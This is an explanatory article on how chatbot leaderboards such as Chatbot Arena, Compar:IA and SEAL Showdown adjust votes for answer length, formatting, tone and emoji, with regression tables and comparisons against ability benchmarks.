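The markdown coefficients depend heavily on whether the regression includes length. Without length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large (0.111 instead of 0.031), the one for bold text nearly three times and the one for headers nearly twice. This is probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to markdown. Adding markdown to the regression lowers the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the effects of markdown were secondary.

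The same reasoning applies to anything the regression leaves out. If long answers also tended to be friendlier, part of the length coefficient could reflect friendliness. The 2024 version had no feature for tone, and Arena later added a separate control for sentiment.

### Which models moved

The next table gives the overall rank of nine models in August 2024, first without style control and then with each of the three versions.

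| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

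Style control brought the ranking closer to what users had reported. GPT-4o-mini fell five places, and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve. Both Claude models rose. The same model came first in every version of the ranking, so its lead didn't depend on length and markdown.

Ranks can make these changes look larger than they are. Models with overlapping confidence intervals often share a place, and five were tied for sixth before the correction. When scores are that close, a model that loses a few points can drop many places. LMSYS published the changes in rank without the changes in points.

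The size of a model's correction depends on both the coefficients and how much the model's answers differ from its opponents'. Controlling for length moved Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, but controlling for markdown alone moved it to 8th. Its answers probably had much less formatting than its rivals' and were only somewhat shorter. The markdown-only regression also overstates the gain, because its coefficients include some of the effect of length. With all four features in the regression, Opus ranked 10th.

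Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length and fell to 13th when it controlled only for markdown, which suggests that the model's answers were fairly short but heavily formatted. Controlling for both left it at 10th, so a leaderboard that adjusted only for length would have ranked it too high.

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, rose substantially along with the Claude models. Llama stayed sixth in the overall ranking but rose from fourth to third on Hard Prompts, a separate ranking that uses only the more demanding questions.

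The corrections were also large on Hard Prompts, where one might expect content to matter more. GPT-4o-mini fell from rank 4 to 11 and Grok-2-mini from 5 to 13. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14 to 7, and controlling for length alone was enough to produce the whole rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place into a tie for first with ChatGPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Athene-70B, a smaller open model, rose from 11 to 7 on Hard Prompts although it slipped from 16 to 17 overall.

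### When longer answers are also better

The regression shows that longer answers won more votes, but not that length was the reason. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and gave the example of a reasoning question. A model that works through the problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to reach the right result. If voters reward correctness, the regression may attribute some of those votes to length.

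One version of this objection is that better models write longer answers. Liu (2026) raised it in a blog post that analyzed 140,000 Arena battles and found that style features alone predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.656. AUC measures how well a score separates wins from losses, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Style therefore helps predict the winner, but this may be partly because stronger models tend to write in that style. If length followed a bell curve and had only the effect that LMSYS estimated, length alone would give an AUC of about 0.57. The two analyses used different data and features, so the gap between the figures is at most a hint that style and strength go together.

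Style control deals with part of this problem by giving every model its own strength in the regression. A good model that is consistently long-winded can have a high strength without raising the length coefficient, which depends mainly on how votes change when a model's answers are longer or shorter than usual. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient comes out too high, and the correction takes too many points from every model that writes long answers, including models whose answers had to be long to be correct.

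The regression could instead underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake. A model may ramble when it can't answer a question correctly, and its longest answers would then be among its worst.

LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and markdown directly. A markdown trial would be fairly simple, since the site could strip the formatting from a random selection of answers without changing the words and see how many votes they lost. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer also removes content that voters may have wanted.

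Style control also assumes that length has the same effect everywhere. The regression uses one coefficient for a poem, a proof and a recipe, and it sets no point at which an answer becomes too long. This assumption can fail. The site's operators later found that style affected votes differently on their leaderboard for models that search the web than in ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they turned style control off by default on that leaderboard in August 2025 while they studied the difference.

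LMSYS also noted that deciding which features count as confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a header can help a reader find the right part of a long answer. The regression removes the average effect of such features from a model's score, whether they helped the reader or only looked impressive. A style-controlled score is an estimate of how a model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting. Users see the answers without that adjustment, so the ordinary score is still the better guide to which ones they will choose.

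### From second column to default

Style control began as an extra ranking beside the main one, and it was still separate in early 2025, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. A preview of xAI's Grok-3 was first in the main ranking and third with style control. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, rose from seventh to fourth with style control, while Google's Gemma-3-27B fell from ninth to twelfth and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max from tenth to twelfth. These changes were smaller than the largest ones of August 2024.

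The operators made style control the default for ordinary chat during the following months. The August 2025 changelog entry on the search leaderboard implies that style control was already the default everywhere else. The change probably came before July 2025, because the changelog has no entry for it and, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), has recorded every change to the ranking method since that month. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a report on battles from April to July 2025, also compared models by their style-controlled scores.

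In early 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. Four of its ten leaderboards, those for text, images as input, search and documents, come in versions with and without style control, so anyone can look up how far a chatbot moves on them when style control is switched off. The leaderboards for web development and for generating or editing images and video have only one version.

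LMArena probably still controls for the four features it used in 2024, because the changelog records no change to them. Its open-source ranking code lets the regression include anything measured about a battle, and comes with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard from 2025 whose style control also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

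In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct two biases unrelated to style. Two months earlier it had begun turning 10% of single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles the answer on the left had an advantage, as did a model from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias, and the coefficients on these features absorb the advantages just as the length coefficient absorbs the effect of length.

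Making style control the default changes what a developer can gain from longer answers. Padding that voters like raises a model's score in an ordinary ranking, but the style-control regression subtracts the average effect of the added length. The model then gains only if its longer answers win more votes than extra length usually does, and it loses points if they win fewer. If two models win equally often but one writes answers half a standard deviation shorter, the 2024 coefficient would put that model about 22 points ahead.

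That is a large margin at the top of the current table. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, copied Arena's style-controlled text scores from October 22, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1517 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1509 each, and tenth place had 1496. First and tenth were 21 points apart, about what half a standard deviation of length was worth in 2024. These scores don't show where the models would stand without the correction, and the coefficient may have changed since 2024. But with scores this close, even a modest difference in how much the leading models write could change their order.

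## How enthusiastic tone and emoji count in live votes

Style control adjusts for an answer's length and layout but not for how friendly it sounds. By early 2025 the site's operators had noticed that newer chatbots were more emotionally expressive than older ones, and they wanted to know whether this won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the regression and called the extended method sentiment control.

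### Labelling tone and counting emoji

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive, critical or frustrated, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Gemini's instructions were to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was cheerful or grim. The emoji feature was the number of emoji in the chatbot's answers.

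LMArena published a sample answer for each class. In the very positive sample, a user asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot calls this "a very specific and delightful question", names James Dean, and continues for more than 200 words with six emoji. In the very negative sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the negative sample, the chatbot criticizes the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. Tone is hard to separate from other qualities in these samples because the very positive answer is also long, the very negative one is also correct, and a voter might reject the negative one for its mistake.

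Each tone has its own column in the regression. The post doesn't explain how the numbers in these columns were coded, but the formula that style control uses for markdown would give 1 if only model A's answer has the tone, −1 if only B's does, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues fitted the regression once with all the features and once with tone and emoji alone:

| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
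|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

### A small effect for tone and none for emoji

Tone affected votes far less than length did. The coefficient for length was more than eight times as large as the one for very positive answers, although Chen and colleagues described the effect of positive sentiment as strong. If these features have the same normalized units as in ordinary style control, one standard deviation of extra length corresponded to about 41 leaderboard points, and one standard deviation of the very positive feature to about 5.

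Every answer belongs to exactly one tone class, so the tone coefficients only have a clear meaning relative to each other. The negative coefficient for neutral means that neutral answers did worse than positive ones when the other features were equal, not that voters punish a neutral tone in itself.

A rough calculation gives the effect in a single battle. Suppose that the columns for very positive and neutral each have a standard deviation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration because the post doesn't give the real ones. A very positive answer then has an advantage over a neutral one of

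0.0285 / 0.5 + 0.0258 / 0.5 ≈ 0.11

in the logarithm of the odds. Between equally strong models whose answers match in length, markdown and emoji, this raises the win rate from 50% to about 53%. A chatbot that was always very positive, facing rivals that were always neutral, would gain about 19 points. That is less than half the value of a standard deviation of length, though it could still be worth several places where scores are close. The coefficients may understate the effect of a rare tone, because a rare feature has a small standard deviation. If few answers were negative, a negative tone could cost an answer more in one battle than its coefficient suggests.

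The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and hardly changed when the regression included tone. The two regressions used different votes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding tone. But if voters had liked long answers mainly because those answers were friendlier, the coefficient should have fallen much further.

With other features held equal, answers with more emoji did not win more votes. The emoji coefficient was slightly negative, worth less than one point, and it stayed slightly negative when Chen and colleagues left out length and markdown. This contradicts the common account that emoji help a chatbot win votes.

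Emoji could still win votes by making an answer sound enthusiastic. In the regression, that benefit would be counted under tone, because Gemini labelled the tone of text that included the emoji, and a row of them probably made a "very positive" label more likely. Chen and colleagues didn't publish a version with emoji alone, which would have shown their total association with votes. Emoji were also rare in the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues counted.

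### Why the raw win rates look larger

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers with each tone beat answers with every other tone, without controlling for any other factors. The next table gives the percentage of battles that the row's tone won against the column's tone.

| Tone | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
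| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, five times the 19 points in the rough calculation above.

Length and layout explain part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues left them out of the regression, the gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients grew from 0.054 to 0.088, so enthusiastic answers tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. With the same assumed standard deviations, the larger gap corresponds to about 31 points, which still leaves 67 of the 98 unexplained.

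Most of the remainder probably reflects which models wrote the answers, because the table, unlike the regression, doesn't correct for each model's strength. The operators had noticed that recent chatbots were more expressive than their predecessors, and recent chatbots are usually also stronger. When voters compare an enthusiastic answer with a neutral one, the enthusiastic one will often come from the better model and win partly for that reason.

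Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users asked for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred a wholehearted insult to a polite answer. Gemini labeled the answers without taking the users' messages into account, so requested and unprovoked insults received the same label.

The sample about Egypt suggests another possible reason, which is that some very negative answers bluntly reject a false premise. A voter who asked a trick question may prefer that to an answer that accepts the premise. Very negative answers still lost to positive and very positive ones. Their coefficient in the full regression was close to zero, so there is little sign that harshness itself wins votes.

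### Which models moved

When the regression controlled for length, markdown, tone and emoji, xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell relative to the ordinary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. Arena described the models that fell as having strong stylistic and emotional appeal and those that rose as more neutral or subdued. These changes reflect the corrections for length and markdown as well as those for tone and emoji, and given the coefficients, length and markdown may account for much of the movement.

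The team said it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Yet the style-control data LMArena released with 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 contained only token and markdown counts, with no labels for tone. If the default ranking still doesn't correct for tone, a chatbot keeps any advantage it gains by sounding enthusiastic, and its developer has more reason to train it to sound friendly than to pad its answers.

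### Tone helps with some questions and hurts with others

Before the operators controlled for any style feature, they had suspected that tone affected votes. Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and its 70-billion-parameter version soon reached the top of the English leaderboard. LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined about 8,300 battles between Llama 3 and five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Excluding ties, Llama 3 won 48% to 51% of its battles against each model.

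LMSYS first checked whether repeated prompts or a few very active voters had inflated the results. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed the win rates very little. Giving every voter equal weight raised Llama 3's overall win rate only from 54.1% to 54.3%. The type of question mattered much more. Llama 3 did best on open-ended creative prompts such as brainstorming and writing, winning around 60% of those battles, and worst on tasks such as mathematics and translation. Its win rate also dropped as prompts became more demanding.

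To measure tone, LMSYS recorded whether each answer contained an exclamation mark and had GPT-3.5 rate its positivity, friendliness and conversational style from 1 to 5. Llama 3 generally scored higher than its opponents on all four measures. All four traits were more common in the battles it won than in those it lost, but LMSYS called the difference relatively small, especially for positivity and friendliness. Even that difference may not be due to tone, because creative prompts tend to get livelier answers and Llama 3 was better at those prompts anyway.

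Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *VibeCheck* without choosing the traits in advance. GPT-4o read small batches of answers from two sets of models and proposed ways in which they differed, such as whether they were formal or friendly. Two smaller language models then decided which answer in each battle had more of each trait. They judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers dropped traits on which the two judges rarely agreed or which didn't distinguish the models. For battles set aside for testing, they then used the ten most distinctive remaining traits to predict which model had written each answer and which answer had won.

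They applied this to battles between Llama 3 and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, using 839 for training and 839 for testing. The traits identified the model 80% of the time but predicted the vote only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A ready-made list of ten common traits predicted votes equally well.

Llama 3 used more formatting, examples and humour than its opponents, and commented less on ethics. All of these traits were associated with winning votes, but the effect of an expressive tone depended on the subject. Humour and emotional expression were associated with wins on writing prompts, which included casual chat and humanities questions, but with losses on science, mathematics and coding prompts, where logical rigour mattered most. Llama 3 won 57% of the writing battles and 44% of the technical ones.

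This may be one reason tone had such a small coefficient in sentiment control. A single coefficient for all prompts averages cases where enthusiasm helps with cases where it hurts. In the mid-2025 data, LMArena classified 26% of prompts as coding, 7% as mathematics, and only 12% as creative writing. A chatbot that is cheerful in stories but plain in proofs could gain more from its tone than the average effect.

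Dunlap and colleagues warn that a trait can correlate with winning without causing it, because accurate answers may also seem more engaging. The test sets were small, with 277 writing battles and 347 technical ones. The judges also made mistakes. In one example, Llama 3 opened with "A nice simple question!" and gave the wrong direction for a parabola, but the judge rated it more technically accurate than GPT-4, which answered correctly.

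### Traits that matter more than enthusiasm

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched a much larger set of votes, the English conversations from two public releases of Arena data with about 100,000 and 140,000 battles. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned to describe each difference with about four active features out of a possible 32. GPT-5 read pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of that feature. A second language model tested the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded features whose descriptions didn't fit.

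Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might decide those votes and their method would probably not detect it. Their results therefore apply to the conversations where tone is most likely to affect votes.

Of the 22 features that remained for Arena, 7 had a statistically significant relationship with votes after a correction for length. These were some of the associations, measured as the difference in win rate between having a feature and facing a rival that has it:

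| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs where it occurred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45 |
| Omits pleasantries and commentary | +5 | 14 |
| Direct and task-focused, without small talk | −6 | 12 |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9 |
| Cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22 |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |

No feature on the Arena list describes enthusiasm or emoji. The nearest ones concern pleasantries and small talk, but they have opposite associations with winning, so they don't clearly show that chatty openings win votes. The paper's opening figure includes an example in which emoji raise the win rate by 15%, but only to illustrate the method. None of the study's seven datasets yielded an emoji feature.

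The figure for formatting seems to conflict with the style control results, in which markdown had little effect on votes. This is partly because Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for model strength, so stronger models that format more could inflate the figure, as with the raw win rates for enthusiastic answers. Removing the technical prompts may have widened the gap further.

Refusing had the largest effect. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest examples were mostly battles in which one chatbot declined a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The scores of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Some of the appeal of a bold, uninhibited chatbot may come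 from what it agrees to write, and this can't be separated from the appeal of its tone by labeling tone alone.

The researchers also used a language model to look for the same traits in 10,000 answer pairs from each of several datasets. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, and flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning. Participants in PRISM, a collection of conversations often about contentious subjects, disliked informality more than any other trait tested. In HH-RLHF, a set of training comparisons from Anthropic, jokes lowered an answer's chance of winning. A reward model trained only on HH-RLHF would steer a chatbot away from jokes that Arena voters tended to reward.

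## Tests on other arenas and against measures of ability

The style coefficients discussed so far come from one website, and its votes alone can't show whether a style-controlled ranking is better than an ordinary one. Other arenas have since fitted similar regressions to votes from different people. Researchers also compared one of these arenas, run by the French government, with benchmarks that measure ability without votes.

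### The French government's arena

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened Compar:IA to the public in October 2024. As on Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and learn the models' names after voting. The service aims to teach the public about language models and to collect preference data in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors need no account, and schools and universities use the site widely. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French.

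Compar:IA published its first leaderboard in November 2025. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French developer Mistral, ranked above models from Google and Alibaba. The French AI school aivancity objected that such votes reflect fluency and writing style more than accuracy. Termignon and colleagues also warn that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win without containing better information, and that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

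*What Wins a Vote?*, a preprint by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent dated September 30, 2026, measured how much presentation affected votes. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study uses French-language votes that picked a winner, and its main analysis covers 137,113 battles between 116 models.

Visitors can continue a conversation after voting, and in 11% of cases they did. The researchers therefore reconstructed each model's text as it stood when the visitor voted, so that later replies couldn't affect the measurements, and removed any hidden reasoning in the data. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression with a strength for every model, as in ordinary style control, and added presentation features in stages.

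### Formatting, length and vocabulary

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The first column gives results for each formatting feature tested separately, the second for all five together, and the third for all five plus length and measures of language.

| Feature | Alone (%) | All formatting (%) | Formatting, length and language (%) |
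|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0 | +19.0 | +11.0 |
| Headers | +22.3 | +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Lists | +16.8 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Emoji | +8.8 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Code blocks | +4.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Length | – | – | +8.3 |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8 |

A 19% increase in the odds raises the win rate between equally strong models from 50% to about 54%. Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features often occur together, just as Chatbot Arena's markdown coefficients shrank when LMSYS added length. The third column covers fewer battles (127,092) because some texts were too short for the language measures. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop in the figure for bold, since the formatting-only estimate on those same battles was 20.4%.

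Emoji had a small positive effect in the French regression, but their coefficient was slightly negative in Chatbot Arena's sentiment control. The French regression doesn't include tone, so its emoji estimate may partly reflect a preference for enthusiastic answers.

The most surprising result concerns vocabulary, which Zilinskas and colleagues measured by sliding a 50-word window through each answer and calculating the share of different words at each position. If 40 of the 50 words are different, the share is 0.8. The average of these shares hardly depends on the answer's length. The simpler method, dividing the number of different words in the whole answer by its total word count, gives lower values for long answers because common words recur.

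An increase of one standard deviation in word variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for any formatting feature in the full regression. The association remained when the researchers ignored common function words (+11.7%) or capitalized words (+13.3%), so names and grammar don't explain it. Voters may dislike repetition and padding, which lower measured variety, but using more specific technical terms would also raise it.

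Variety mattered mainly in longer answers, where it raised the odds by 16.5%, compared with 4.5% in shorter ones. Length showed the opposite pattern, raising the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones. A single length coefficient would therefore deduct too few points from a model that expands a very short answer and too many from one that expands an already long answer.

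The effect of formatting also depended on the task. Code blocks helped when the user asked for code (+13.1%) but hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%), which may be why their overall effect was close to zero. Bold text had a positive estimated effect in all 14 subjects tested, from education (+15.0%) to politics (+63.7%). Its estimated effect in translation tasks was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers sorted the tasks by keywords without checking how accurate this was, so the task results are tentative.

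### Why the coefficients differ in scale

The 2024 coefficient for bold text on Chatbot Arena corresponds to an increase of about 1.9% in the odds of winning. The French estimate is about ten times as large, but the two studies measure bold text in different units, so the difference doesn't show that French voters care more about it.

Suppose one answer has 12 bold passages and its rival has 8. Chatbot Arena's relative measure is 0.2 in this case, but 1 if one answer has a single bold passage and its rival has none. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Dividing by a standard deviation doesn't make the measures equivalent, because they still rank the two gaps in opposite order. The French and American figures also come from different years, models and voters.

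*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena's formula, so its results can be compared more closely with Chatbot Arena's. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a language-model conference and an online site then compared the chatbots with each other and with NVIDIA's own version. In the first round, lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had larger coefficients than length (0.169). In the second round, after further training, the coefficient was 0.394 for length and about zero for bold text.

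Part of that change is probably chance, since the regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes. The chatbots also changed between rounds. Even with the same formula, a standard deviation is a larger difference in length when the competing answers vary more, and some of the first-round chatbots wrote very little. Together the two rounds are evidence of a general preference for longer and more formatted answers, but they aren't enough to determine which feature matters most.

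### Votes after longer conversations

If bold text helps mainly by making a quick impression, it should matter less once a voter has seen more of both models. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes after a single prompt with votes after two or more, which made up 11.3% of the total. Each additional standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% after one prompt but by only 7.4% after two or more. When the regression included length and language, the increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety changed much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

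Visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder questions, more patience or less satisfactory first answers. They might have cared less about bold text even if they had voted immediately, so the finding doesn't show that a longer conversation makes people ignore formatting.

The way the researchers measured formatting may also contribute, because they counted it across all of a model's replies up to the vote. Ten extra bold passages spread over five replies are less noticeable than ten in one, but the regression treats both as the same difference. If this were the main reason, the effect of length should also have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

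Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers guide readers to the main points, and that this help matters more when voters know little else about the two models. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning from educational material. But the analysis didn't find that the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, so it doesn't directly support the explanation. They propose testing it by randomly adding or removing formatting without changing the words.

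### Scale AI's users

Scale AI sells evaluation services to AI developers and has a commercial interest in offering an alternative to Arena's leaderboard. Its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, collects votes inside a chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice and occasionally see a second answer from another model. They then vote for the better answer, with both models' names hidden.

The users differ from Chatbot Arena's early hobbyists and researchers. About 60% took part in three battles or fewer, and 89% had a college education. Coding made up only 12% of their prompts, and most questions needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer.

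These users also favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up most of the rest. That is an extreme difference in length, and these figures, like the raw win rates for tone, don't correct for the strength of the models.

Style control substantially changed the September 2025 leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most verbose models, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had noticed that o3 often returned plain text through the API, so some of its disadvantage came from the lack of formatting. With all the controls applied, o3 was ninth again.

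Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, although Termignon and colleagues had expected slow answers to make a worse impression. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could explain the result. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second to seventh.

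The report gives ranks and score changes but no coefficients, so readers can't compare the size of its effects with those in other arenas. Scale AI also withholds the votes behind the ranking to stop developers from manipulating the leaderboard by training on them. As a result, independent researchers can't refit the regression, though they can do this with Compar:IA's data.

### Specialized arenas

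The task and the audience affect which features win votes. Chatbot Arena's separate section for models with web access collected about 12,650 votes in spring 2025. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a fact, such as a date or a name, where a long reply is less useful.

Answers with more citations also won more often (0.209). To test whether relevance mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and almost the same, 0.273, for irrelevant ones. Voters can see at once how many sources an answer lists, but they have to open the links to check whether those sources support it. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations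 may have had other strengths.

Clinicians seem less influenced by length. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences, mostly from doctors, who asked their own medical questions. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for rejected ones. But when the regression included the models' strengths and formatting, the length coefficient was close to zero, while bold text and lists still had statistically significant effects. Style control changed the ratings little, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two versions, though Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first to third. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of length.

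For chatbots that interpret images, *VisionArena* (2024) found that controlling for style greatly changed the ranking in captioning, where users ask for a picture to be described. If both descriptions are reasonable, voters have little besides style to choose by.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, removes markdown rather than estimating its effect. The site instructs the models to write plain text, and a second language model then makes the formatting consistent. Neither answer can win votes through bold text, but both lose any headings that might have helped the reader, and they can still differ in length.

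### Comparing the rankings with ability

Compar:IA uses style control by default, and switching it off can move a model dozens of places. On July 27, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control and 47th without it. The August 2025 version of Mistral Medium ranked 28th with style control and second without it. Many people would find the order with style control more believable, but their expectations come partly from other rankings, so they can't serve as an independent test. Some surprising results also remained after the correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash still ranked above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it scored 140 to the newer model's 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

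Zilinskas and colleagues therefore tested whether style control brought the whole ranking closer to measured ability. They matched Compar:IA's models to published scores on that index and six individual benchmarks, using only scores for the same version of each model. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The next table compares the raw ranking with one adjusted for formatting and one adjusted for formatting, length and language.

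| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
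| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven comparisons, but every 95% interval for the change included zero. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014 (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054). The seven results also aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several comparisons and models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others.

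By a rough calculation, even a perfect adjustment for formatting would have raised the correlation with the index by too little for this test to detect. On the battles used for this comparison, the raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.967. If the adjustment removed only the influence of formatting, and that influence was unrelated to ability, the raw ranking's correlation with the index should be about 0.967 times the adjusted ranking's. A perfect adjustment would then have raised the correlation from 0.717 to about 0.74 (0.717 / 0.967). That gain of 0.02 is well inside the interval, so the data are compatible with both a perfect correction and one that takes too many points from strong models.

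For the fuller adjustment, the correlation with the raw ratings was 0.931, and the expected rise, by the same reasoning, was about 0.05. The measured change was −0.081, with an interval from −0.199 to +0.005, which excludes such a rise. This suggests that also adjusting for length and language removed something correlated with ability. The calculation is approximate because it mixes two kinds of correlation and applies figures from all 116 models to the 38 with an index score.

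Even a clear fall in the correlation with benchmarks wouldn't prove over-correction. If developers trained the strongest models to use the most bold text, and bold text won votes without helping anyone, the extra votes would go mainly to strong models and bring the raw ranking closer to the benchmarks. Removing those votes would then lower the correlation even though the adjustment worked as intended. On Compar:IA, models that formatted more did have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60.

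Two of the models that moved most, GPT-5.3 and the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium, have no matching score on the Epoch index, so the test can't show whether their large changes brought them closer to where their abilities would place them. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming also measure only part of what visitors want from a chatbot when they ask about cooking, politics or a job application.

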